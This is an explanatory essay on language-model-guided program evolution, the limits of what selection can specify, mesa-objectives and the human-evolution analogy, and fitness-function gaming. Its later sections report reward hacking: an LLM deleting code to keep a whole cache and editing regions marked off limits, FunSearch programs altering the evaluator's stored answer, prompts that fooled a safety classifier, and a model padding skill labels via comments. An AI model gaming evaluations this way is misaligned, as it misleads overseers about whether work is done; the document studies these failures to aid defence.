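AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of blocks and using his method twice takes 7×7 = 49.

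Novikov and colleagues note that some methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but unlike the new one, they can't be applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six rounds of the new method use about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, although the number of multiplications doesn't measure running time.

Evolution started with a program that used gradient descent to search for multiplication methods, and improved that procedure rather than replacing it. The evaluator ran each candidate program from several random starting points, then scored it on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. Over 15 mutations, the language model added random noise to help the search explore, and a penalty that pushed the numbers in a solution towards whole and half values, so that rounding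 them would give an exact method.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent. Many of the improvements were small. In the kissing-number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records and advised on how to formulate them.

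The engineering results were also compared with human work. An evolved rule for dividing up matrix multiplications made a key piece of software 23 per cent faster than the experts' rule did, and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. Google also deployed an evolved scheduler across its data centres.

In the white paper, the DeepMind team reports ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time. The system did worse on the matrix task without evolution, without background text in the prompt, without the stronger model, without prompts that evolve alongside the programs, or when only one function could change. It also did worse on the kissing-number problem when the team removed either evolution or background text.

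In the version without evolution, the language model received the same initial program every time. That version's poor results show that building on earlier successes helped on these two tasks. The team did not report a version that kept only the best program so far, so it is unclear whether the archive or the islands were necessary.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) gave results from a year of wider use. AlphaEvolve improved a system that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent. In an electricity-grid planning problem, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14 per cent to over 88 per cent. It also produced quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones. The logistics company FM Logistic used it to find routes 10.4 per cent more efficient than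 its previous ones.

These are improvements over existing solutions, but DeepMind did not report what a simpler search with the same language model would have found. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers on 9 July 2026, after a private preview that began in December 2025, according to *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026).

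### When a coding agent replaces the single edit

In AlphaEvolve, fixed software decides which programs the language model sees and when to test its edits. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) gave those decisions to a coding agent, a language model that can use tools and work through many steps on its own. They call the result an agentic variation operator. To produce one new version, the agent may read documentation, compare earlier versions, write code, measure its speed and fix its mistakes.

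The team used it to speed up attention, a central operation in language models, on NVIDIA chips. Over seven days without human intervention, the agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. The final program was up to 3.5 per cent faster than NVIDIA's expert-written library and up to 10.5 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading open-source alternative. The largest single gain came from always computing a correction instead of first testing whether it was needed, because the processor no longer had to wait for the test.

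Chen and colleagues also compared the agent with three earlier evolutionary systems on the same hardware, with about 11 hours for each task. The agent's programs were about 31 per cent faster than those of the best rival. The systems may not have used the same language model or processed the same amount of text, however, so some of the gain may have come from a better model or more processing.

In the main experiment, the agent worked on a single line of descent instead of a population. It saved a new version only if it gave correct results and was at least as fast as the best so far, much like the Berlin students' rule of 1964. Another component monitored the agent and suggested new directions when it got stuck. Without this monitor, the best program found for one task after a day's search ran in 34.6 microseconds, compared with 18.4 with the monitor. Removing the agent's reference documents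 raised the time only slightly, to 18.8 microseconds.

A population still helped in a preliminary test. Eight agents that shared their programs every four hours found solutions that ran 4 to 13 per cent faster than the best from eight isolated agents with the same total budget. *GEAR* (2026) similarly adds a population to an agent that runs machine-learning experiments.

People who use an agent this way give up control over more of the search. They no longer write the rules for choosing parents or decide when to run a test. They still define the task and the final test. Because the agent saves each successful version, they can also see later what changed.

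### How much of the gain comes from evolution?

A language model can write good programs without any evolution, so a fair test has to compare evolution with asking the model many times. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares evolution with two simple methods. Repeated sampling gives the model the same prompt every time and keeps the best answer. Sequential sampling produces 20 programs at a time and shows the model three programs from the previous batch, chosen at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of their scores.

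Google keeps AlphaEvolve's code closed, so Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same kind. They gave each method $20 per problem, models from the same Gemini 2.5 family and the same minimal instructions. The $20 paid for 2,000 programs from repeated sampling, 1,200 from sequential sampling and 500 to 800 from ShinkaEvolve. On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling did so on six. Five of the nine are shown here, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

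| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
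| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and probably much larger, so its column isn't a fair comparison. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem because of the cost, so luck could have affected some of its results.

The simple methods also did well on other tasks. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems when every method could produce 50 programs. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a specialised evolutionary system, in six of ten machine-learning competitions, but repeated sampling beat it in only two.

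How people described the problem often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve reached the best known circle packing in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three with minimal instructions. In the uncertainty problem, a candidate describes a mathematical function, and better functions give a lower bound. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed the function eight terms instead of four and rescaled the terms to avoid numerical errors. With these changes, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

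Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, responded that the simple methods do not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and proposed a different one, Hill Sampling. It asks for up to 512 edits to the best program so far, keeps the best result if it is at least as good as that program, and repeats. With the same number of model responses, it did better than repeated sampling on circle packing and on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, and about the same on a problem about sets of numbers. It also beat AlphaEvolve's published results on the first two, with a circle-packing score of 2.635983, but fell short on the third.

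Hill Sampling is itself a simple evolutionary algorithm, with one parent and many children per generation. Its success suggests that selection can be valuable even when archives, islands and crossover add little.

Counting programs or model responses can hide differences in how much computation methods use, because an evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs and so takes more to process. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution or Illusion?* that the ranking of evolutionary methods changes with the budget and with how people divide it between separate runs and longer ones. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), they then compared three evolutionary systems with repeated sampling using equal amounts of computation, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes.

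The researchers used 600 evolutionary runs on five tasks. Two were mathematical, and three came from ADRS-Bench, a set of computer-systems problems associated with Cheng and colleagues' *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), a paper on AI-driven systems research. These three involved scheduling requests to a language model, planning cheap data transfers and ordering database transactions. On average, an evolutionary proposal used nearly six times as many tokens as an independent sample. After the researchers equalised token use and removed programs that exploited the evaluators, evolution led by 5 per cent or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and system, and sampling led slightly in one.

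In the other three combinations, all involving the Heilbronn problem, evolution led by 23 to 28 per cent. The problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that improving a good arrangement keeps producing better ones in this problem, while on the other tasks starting afresh works almost as well. The comparison also somewhat favoured sampling, because it stopped when the independent samples ran out, while the evolutionary runs were still improving. In tests with other language models, the size of evolution's advantage also varied with the model.

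Evolution did better than prompting alone in a study of programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) gave each method 64 proposals per run and repeated each search ten times. Prompting alone improved little after the first few attempts, while evolution kept improving. The study limited proposals but not tokens, so evolution may have used more tokens.

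Records of individual runs help explain why elaborate searches often gain so little. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues analysed 121 runs of 100 steps each in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). The best program was typically four to six edits away from the starting program, and most of the other steps produced nothing useful. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common edits adjusted numerical constants, but edits that changed the program's structure, made it more efficient or brought in an outside library were more likely to raise the score.

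## How much of what people want can selection pass on?

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that people who create an AI through learning or evolution can influence its final state only indirectly, through the initial state, the algorithm and the process that follows. If they programmed it directly, they could write goals into the code. Chalmers thought that people using evolution could still select for certain kinds of action and so produce systems disposed to act in those ways.

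Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI risk, went further in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, arguing that evolutionary programming does not precisely preserve its target in the code it generates. The code does what people asked most of the time under the conditions they tested, but it may also do something else. He therefore considered the method unsuited to what he called Friendly AI, which would have to improve itself repeatedly while keeping exactly the same goal. His earlier essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives directed evolution as an example of a design that relies on chance and maintains no fixed target.

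Neither author measured how much control people lose. Part of the answer is a matter of arithmetic.

### Selection measured in bits

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. Choosing one of eight takes three bits, because three halvings reduce eight to one. If a search scores λ candidates and keeps only the best, the scores affect the rest of the run only by determining which candidate survives. Each generation can therefore pass on at most log₂ λ bits about the fitness function.

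Selecting one of 1,000 candidates conveys at most just under 10 bits. A run of 1,000 generations therefore conveys at most about 10,000 bits, or 1.2 kilobytes, which is roughly 200 words of plain text, and the software has to score a million candidates along the way. Larger populations help little. Selecting from a million candidates per generation would convey at most about 20 bits instead of 10, and would require a thousand times as much scoring.

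Real searches can fall well below this ceiling. In the 100-bit problem described earlier, the simplest algorithm either keeps or rejects each child, so each trial provides at most one bit of information. Finding a particular 100-bit string therefore takes at least about 100 trials. The search actually takes about 1,070 on average, so it gains roughly a tenth of a bit per trial.

Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, proved that limits of this kind apply to every search that learns about the fitness function only by comparing scores. Their proof counts the ways a run can go. Suppose people want one particular string of 20 bits, which could be any of about a million, and the best of four candidates survives each generation. If we fix all the random choices in advance, five generations can unfold in at most 4⁵ = 1,024 ways, so the run can return at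 most that many strings. If every string is equally likely to be the target, the chance of returning the right one is at most about one in 1,000. No search of this form can guarantee success in fewer than ten generations, whatever mutation and crossover it uses.

The same reasoning applies to lists of numbers. Halving the remaining error in each of 100 numbers takes at least about 100 comparisons. Setting each of a billion neural-network weights to within one part in 256 would take about eight billion comparisons. A useful network needs fewer, because many different settings of the weights work about equally well, but the number needed still grows with how many things people want to specify.

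A search can extract more from the same scores if it keeps many candidates or uses their full ranking. The maximum is the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, which gives these figures for 1,000 candidates:

| What the search uses | Maximum per generation | Maximum over 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| The single best candidate | 10 bits | 1.2 kilobytes |
| Which 500 candidates form the better half | 995 bits | 124 kilobytes |
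| The complete ranking | 8,530 bits | 1.1 megabytes |

Much of this extra information may never reach the program people take away, because it describes the make-up of a whole population and the search returns one candidate. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) prove a biological version of this in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. Selection puts at least as much information into a population's composition as into a genome drawn from it, and at least as much into that genome as into the organism's traits.

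Estimated limits for natural selection are small too. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, gives the example of two parents with 16 offspring, only two of which reproduce, which amounts to three bits of selection. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates his 1995 result that selection pressure limits how fast the information expressed in any part of an organism can grow, typically to a small fraction of a bit per generation. By then, the physicist David MacKay had argued that sexual reproduction allows much faster gains. The bound that Hledík and colleagues prove depends on population size and on how much fitness varies within the population.

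Teytaud and Gelly's limits do not cover methods that use the scores themselves, or gradients. A gradient gives a network with a billion weights a billion numbers at each step, which is a large advantage in fitting the network to a measure of success. But all of this information is about the measure, so if people have chosen one that rewards the wrong thing, a method with more feedback will reproduce their mistake more closely.

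Ignoring exact scores also has a benefit. *Lower Bounds for Evolution Strategies*, a later chapter by Teytaud, links the robustness of evolution strategies to their use of ranks alone. For example, if an evaluator makes the best score a thousand times too large, the ranking stays the same, so the search does too.

### What people supply before selection begins

A few kilobytes is too little to specify a large program from scratch, yet searches do return large working programs. Most of what these programs contain comes from the ingredients, the starting program or the source of the variations.

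If random variation would produce a suitable program with probability p, selection has to supply only about log₂(1/p) bits to find it. Four operations and two kinds of tip allow 256 small trees, so picking out one takes eight bits. The larger set of ingredients allows 800,000 trees, so picking out one takes almost 20 bits. If a language model writes the right edit once in 1,000 attempts, selection has to supply about ten bits, provided that a test can recognise that edit.

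The 100-step runs that Pelleriti and colleagues analysed show how little selection can contribute to a program. The best program was typically five edits away from the starting program, and choosing which five of the 100 edits to keep takes about 26 bits of information. The language model wrote the code in those five edits, though it was given some of the scores, and these also influenced its edits.

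People can increase their control without a better fitness function by starting from a program they understand, or by restricting the representation so that every candidate has a property they need. The polynomial search's rule for division by zero was one such restriction. A language model is harder to restrict. It contributes useful knowledge of programming, but also habits that nobody chose for the task, and selection removes a bad habit only if it lowers the score.

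### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose people evolve a program that takes a 32-bit number and answers yes or no, and they score it on 1,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs. A perfect score fixes the program's answers to those 1,000 inputs but doesn't constrain its answers to the rest, so two programs with perfect scores could disagree on every other input. Even a million tests would cover only about 0.02 per cent of the inputs.

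Most of the programs that fit the tests are bizarre. A search may be very unlikely to find them, but that is because of how the search is set up, since these programs pass the tests. If people allow only formulas of the form ax²+bx+c, the values at −1, 0 and 1 determine the whole formula. The cubic x³+x²+1 could match the target at those points and miss it elsewhere only because the representation allowed cubes. A preference for short programs narrows the choice in a similar way. Both rely on an assumption about the problem, and the no-free-lunch theorem implies that no such assumption suits every problem.

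Random testing gives a limited guarantee. If a finished program passes 1,000 fresh cases drawn at random from all possible inputs, people can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on less than 0.3 per cent of those inputs. For a program that takes a 32-bit input, that still allows almost 13 million wrong answers. These could all fall among inputs that matter a great deal, such as sensor readings during an emergency.

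Passing the cases used during the search is much weaker evidence, because the candidates have had many chances to fit those cases. Storing the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no tests takes 1,000 bits, and a run that keeps the best of 1,000 candidates in each of 1,000 generations can convey ten times that, enough to memorise every answer. Fogel's team had to guard against this kind of memorising.

A program that answers correctly may also overwrite a file or leave a network connection open. Unless the evaluator checks for these effects, the program will score the same as one without them. Yudkowsky fairly describes this problem when he remarks that evolved code may do something else on the side.

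### Drift between equally good candidates

Chance decides between candidates with equal scores. Suppose half of a population handles leap years correctly, the other half does not, and no test includes 29 February. If the candidates are otherwise equal, each version has an even chance of eventually taking over.

This process, called drift, is slow in a large population. If 1,000 candidates all have the same score and the software picks parents at random, it takes about 2,000 generations on average before every candidate descends from a single ancestor. A candidate with the best score takes over in only about 13 generations if the software picks each parent by drawing two candidates at random and keeping the better one. But drift can be quick in searches with one parent, where a child with an equal score may replace the parent at once. Schulte and colleagues' mutation experiments showed that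 variants with equal scores are common.

Hledík and colleagues measure genetic information by asking how differently a DNA sequence could have evolved under identical conditions. If strong selection fixes n positions, those positions hold 2n bits, because each could have been any of four letters. The remaining positions are random and would probably differ if evolution ran again. The human genome has room for about six billion bits, but the researchers expect it to contain far less.

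People can apply the same test to an evolved program by repeating the search with different random numbers. Features that appear every time probably come from the fitness function or something else in the setup. If a feature varies from run to run, people did not succeed in specifying it.

Drift can also remove things that people put in deliberately. Suppose the starting program includes a check that rejects malformed input, and no test depends on that check. If each generation has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the check and almost no chance of restoring it, the check has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations and about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. If the score rewards speed and the check takes time, selection will probably remove it sooner.

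The same calculation explains why Yudkowsky required exact preservation. If a system rewrites itself many times, even a small risk of losing its goal at each step can become a large one. The calculation also shows how much his objection depends on the application. People who evolve a packing rule can test the final version and stop changing it. They can also keep an important check outside the part of the program that evolves, as AlphaEvolve's markers allow. These measures help much less with a system that keeps modifying itself and whose goal nobody can write down as a test.

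Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about neural networks, whose users have no idea how the network reaches its decisions. His argument therefore gives developers no clear reason to prefer neural networks to evolved programs.

### Selecting behaviour without selecting aims

Some programs have an aim of their own in the sense that they search for whatever scores well by an internal measure. A chess program, for example, compares possible moves and plays the one it rates highest. People who write such a program themselves choose its internal measure, but when training or evolution produces one, they choose only the outer measure used to train or select it.

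Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the outer measure the base objective and the internal one the mesa-objective. The outer process picks the system whose behaviour scores best on the base objective, but that system chooses its behaviour by what scores best on its mesa-objective. The outer process compares only behaviour, so it ranks two systems with different aims equally whenever those aims lead to the same actions.

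In one example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and all the doors in training happen to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things will get identical scores. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, where the second agent will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

More varied mazes would solve that problem, but another example is harder to fix. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An observer could tell from the delay that the lamp earns the reward. The delay doesn't affect selection, because an agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons press the button equally often. Selection therefore conveys zero bits about which of the two aims the winner has.

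When computation is limited, selection may even favour a system that pursues an easier substitute over one that pursues the real objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child that cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child that dislikes pain avoids the injury with far less thought.

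This argument applies only to systems that have aims, and many evolved programs, such as a sorting routine, have none. Hubinger and colleagues say that the conditions under which training produces internal search are very poorly understood. They were mainly concerned with gradient descent, so developers would still face the difficulty if they abandoned evolution.

### Is human evolution a good example?

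Natural selection favoured human ancestors according to their inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes reached later generations, including copies passed on by relatives. Yet few people try to maximise this number. They want food, company and freedom from pain, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to explain how a system produced by selection can have aims that differ from those selection rewarded. In a footnote, they call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say it would not stand up to intense scrutiny.

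In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that evolution never acted directly on human values. It shaped the brain's learning process and reward circuitry, and each person's values then formed during life. Gradient descent directly adjusts the network that does the thinking, so Pope considers a person's learning a better guide to AI training than evolution. He initially gave human learning about 60 per cent of the weight as evidence and human evolution 4 per cent, but later shifted a lot of weight to results from machine learning.

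Pope also argues that evolution could not have made people value genetic fitness. Selection can act only on differences between individuals, and no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so none could have valued it more than others. Hubinger and colleagues add a related point that early humans could not have learned about DNA from their senses, so an aim that referred to it would have had to be innate.

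In a second essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Death then erases nearly everything the brain has learned, except what passes on through culture. No sensible developer would divide computing power this way. Pope also regards modern people as a separate training run, rather than as ancestral people moved to a new environment, because they grew up in the modern world.

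Other critics question whether evolution failed at all. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, points out that human intelligence has enormously increased the success of human genes. That is true, but an agent that goes to red objects also does very well as long as all the doors are red. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that if the analogy holds at all, AI systems should mostly do what people selected them to do. The agent in the maze does so by going to red objects, which earned it a high score, but its makers wanted it to go to doors.

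Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, argues that Pope goes too far in dismissing evolution entirely as evidence. He says the same standard would rule out most comparisons with past cases, since the mechanism is rarely identical. Pope replies in a comment on the *Response* that two situations can look alike but have such different causes that people can learn nothing about one from the other.

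Pope has the stronger argument about gradient descent. Human evolution happened once, under conditions that are hard to reconstruct, and worked through a mechanism that ordinary AI training lacks. It is therefore poor evidence about how often, or how badly, a trained system's aims will differ from its makers'.

The more basic claim, that the same behaviour can come from different aims, does not depend on human history. It follows from how selection works, as the maze and the lamp show. Pope does not deny that such gaps occur. He points out that most people would refuse to press a button that maximised their reward but killed a relative they loved, so human learning does not make people pursue reward itself. He expects a person's values to stay close to what that person has found rewarding, which would make those values easier to predict than the evolutionary analogy suggests.

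His point about variation also applies to evolutionary programming, where selection cannot favour a property people want if no candidate has it. A language model may have an advantage because its training text is full of human concepts. People could select among systems that already represent ideas such as honesty or harm, whereas no ancestral humans understood genetic fitness, so natural selection could not favour those who did.

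Pope's objection about two levels is weaker when the evolving program itself learns. In the AlphaEvolve example described earlier, evolution changes a program that trains an image classifier, and gradient descent then sets the classifier's weights. Evolution influences those weights only through the training program, much as genes influence values through the brain. Hubinger and colleagues expected that searches over network designs might work indirectly in this way.

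People still have advantages over natural selection, because they can choose both the inner and outer measures of success and examine what each candidate learns. The difference in how often the two levels update is also likely to be far smaller than in human evolution. Pope suggests that anyone worried about having recreated human evolution should look for a component that updates about a billion times as often as the outer search.

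## How do evolved programs score well without doing the job?

A candidate games its fitness function when it scores well without doing what its designers intended. In reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error with a numerical reward, this is usually called reward hacking. Selection spreads this behaviour because it raises the score, whereas the untested leap-year bug in the previous section could spread only by chance.

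In some recorded cases, the scoring formula rewarded the wrong thing. In others, the tests covered too little, or the software that ran them had a fault. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady, rhythmic signal. Each candidate was a physical circuit, made by setting switches that connected transistors on a board. Bird and Layzell left out capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's rhythm, to see whether evolution could find another way to keep time. The fitness function rewarded circuits for producing any signal, for having a frequency near 25,000 cycles per second, and for holding that frequency steady.

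*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that earned a nearly perfect score. But when the researchers connected an oscilloscope, they saw its output frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver, with metal tracks on the board acting as an antenna and the transistors amplifying signals from nearby computers. It scored well because the evaluator sampled the output for only two milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and some of the radio signals stayed steady for that long.

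Bird and Layzell had given credit for any signal, even noise, so that the search would have somewhere to start, but this also rewarded amplifiers. A longer sample would have exposed the fluctuations, but a circuit that picked up a steady transmission could still have passed, because the score didn't require the circuit to generate the signal itself.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes a simulated example. In the 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that walked quickly, and scored them on the horizontal speed of their centre of mass. According to Dharna and colleagues, the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over instead of walking.

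A rough calculation shows why taller creatures scored better. When a pole of height h topples, its centre of mass moves sideways by about h/2. The time it takes to fall grows with the square root of h, so the average speed does too. A creature four times as tall therefore scores about twice as well just by falling over.

### Tests that cover too little

Claus Wilke and colleagues worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for space in a computer. For a 2001 study, the team wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so the software tested every mutant in a separate environment and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent.

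Replication rates eventually rose anyway. The team discovered that the organisms stopped copying themselves when they received the test environment's particular inputs, but copied themselves quickly outside the test. They didn't need to understand the test to do this. Once a mutation made an organism stop on those inputs, the filter could no longer detect faster replication in its descendants.

The best-documented case of inadequate tests comes from automatic program repair. GenProg used genetic programming to fix bugs in C programs. Each candidate was a patch, a list of edits to the original program. A mutation deleted a statement, inserted a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replaced one statement with another, with equal probability. The fitness function counted the tests that the patched program passed, giving double weight to those that the original program failed.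 A run succeeded when a patch passed every test.

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, reports that GenProg repaired 55 of 105 defects in eight open-source programs totaling 5.1 million lines of code, at an average cost of $7.32 per repair. The result won a bronze award in a 2012 contest for human-competitive results, according to SIGEVO's *Scalable Human Competitive Software Repair*.

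Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues rechecked the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015).

| Result | Defects | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repaired | 55 | 414 |
| Passed all the existing tests when rerun | 18 | 110 |
| Correct | 2 | 5 |

GenProg's evaluator accepted patches for 55 defects, but the patches fixed only 2. Qi and colleagues also found that 36 of the 105 defects were deliberate changes to what a program did, not bugs, so even a perfect system could have fixed only 69 bugs.

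The drop from 55 to 18 came from faults in the evaluator. For libtiff, an image-processing library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not whether the resulting image was right. For the PHP programming language, the test script was itself written in PHP, and the evaluator ran it on the patched version. The evaluator also didn't check the part of the result that records a crash, so a patch that damaged PHP enough to crash the test script could count as a pass.

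The number fell from 18 to 2 because the tests covered too little. Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 had the same effect as a single change that removed functionality, such as deleting a block of code or returning early from a function.

A patch can get full marks by deleting code. Suppose a program passes 100 tests and fails one because a safety check rejects valid input. Under GenProg's scoring, the original program gets 100 points and a perfect repair gets 102. Deleting the check also gets 102, unless a test contains bad input that the check should reject. Patches to libtiff removed a faulty check this way and reopened a security hole that let attackers run code. Other patches left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

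Deletions were also easy to find, since they made up a third of all mutations. Correct repairs were rare among the patches GenProg could build. A later repair system could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have built only three of those patches. Most defects caused only one test to fail, so a partial repair scored no better than the original program and gave the search no guidance.

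Qi and colleagues then corrected the evaluator, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on the cases it had got wrong. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them incorrect. After the team added two more tests to rule those out, GenProg produced no patches, because its search could not reach correct ones.

The team also wrote a much simpler system, Kali, that could only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg, and correct patches for three, compared with two for GenProg.

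### Faults in the evaluator

Evaluator faults also affect searches in which a language model writes the variations. A language model stores intermediate results for every token in its prompt, and for long prompts this key-value cache can take up as much memory as the model itself. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved rules for choosing which results to discard, and scored each rule on how well the model could still answer questions about a long text.

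In two of four runs, the best rule scored 95.6 on the full benchmark when it was supposed to discard 88 per cent of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with nothing discarded. The researchers thought these scores were suspiciously close, so they checked which tokens the two rules kept and found that both kept all of them.

The original code put the k most important tokens at the end of a list and returned only the last k entries. The language model had deleted the few characters that selected those entries, so the function returned the whole list. The evaluator didn't check the list's length. The team restored the missing characters and made the evaluator reject any rule that exceeded the limit. The two rules then scored 68.2 and 27.0, well below the 84.6 of the team's best rule.

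In a longer run, the same trick displaced a good program. After 1,073 steps, the best rule scored about 91 while discarding 83 per cent of the cache. By step 1,264, it had been replaced by a rule that scored about 96 and discarded nothing. This time the change was in code that the researchers had marked as off limits. They had assumed that OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, would enforce the markers, but it did not, and its standard prompt to the language model did not mention them. Markers can protect an important check only if the software rejects edits outside the permitted region.

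FunSearch, the system that found the record cap set, had similar problems. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues about programs that altered their own input values, or returned complex numbers where the evaluator expected ordinary ones. Others returned lists of identical values, which triggered special cases in the scoring. One program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match. Novikov suspects that evolving code is especially prone to such problems because code has many ways to interfere with the system that runs it.

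Some evaluators are themselves neural networks, and people can't find their faults by reading the code. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues developed Rainbow Teaming, which evolves prompts that lead a language model to give unsafe answers, so that researchers can find its weaknesses. At first, a prompt's fitness was the probability, according to a second model acting as a classifier, that the answer was unsafe. The search found odd prompts that made the classifier label safe answers as unsafe, and the archive of prompts filled up with attacks that didn't work. The team switched to a judge that compares answers instead of scoring them, and Samvelyan reports that it was harder to fool.

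A system called ACES evolves programming puzzles meant to require many different combinations of skills. One language model writes each puzzle and its solution, and another labels the skills involved. In an experiment that started with only three puzzles, the first model added comments that described simple code as requiring advanced skills. The second model included those skills in its labels, so the collection looked far more varied than it was. The developers fixed this by showing the second model only the code, without the comments.

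David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) used an evolution strategy to train a player for the video game Doom. To save time, they scored candidates in a neural network's imitation of the game. The search found a way of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. This way of moving would have failed in the real game, and worked only because the imitation was wrong in situations unlike its training data.

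### How one false score takes over a run

A false score affects selection the same way a real one does. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) warn in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that a single program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search worthless. Their system, Vesper, uses coding agents to evolve programs. They tested it on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of the radii is as large as possible. The best programs reach a sum of about 2.636, but some of Vesper's programs scored more than ten billion.

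With Vesper's settings, such a program can spread quickly. The population has five islands with at most five programs each. The software draws 70 per cent of parents from the top fifth of an island, which is one program when the island is full. A program that leads a full island with a false score therefore becomes the parent of about 70 per cent of the island's new programs, and they often inherit its trick. It keeps the lead until another program with a false score displaces it.

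The islands form a ring, and after every 50 new programs the software copies top programs to neighbouring islands. A false winner can therefore reach all five islands within four rounds of copying, or about 200 programs. Runs with the stronger of two language models and no check for gaming averaged about 450 to 750 programs.

Dividing a population into islands doesn't protect against false scores. When FunSearch restarts a weak island with the best program from another, it also spreads any false score that program has. A search with a single line of descent is even more vulnerable, because once it accepts a false score, it will reject every later program that does the job.

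### What repairs have achieved

The right fix depends on what the score fails to measure. New tests of the deleted features would have exposed GenProg's bad patches. The cache rules that kept everything broke a limit on size, and only a check of the size could reveal this, because a model with its full cache answers well.

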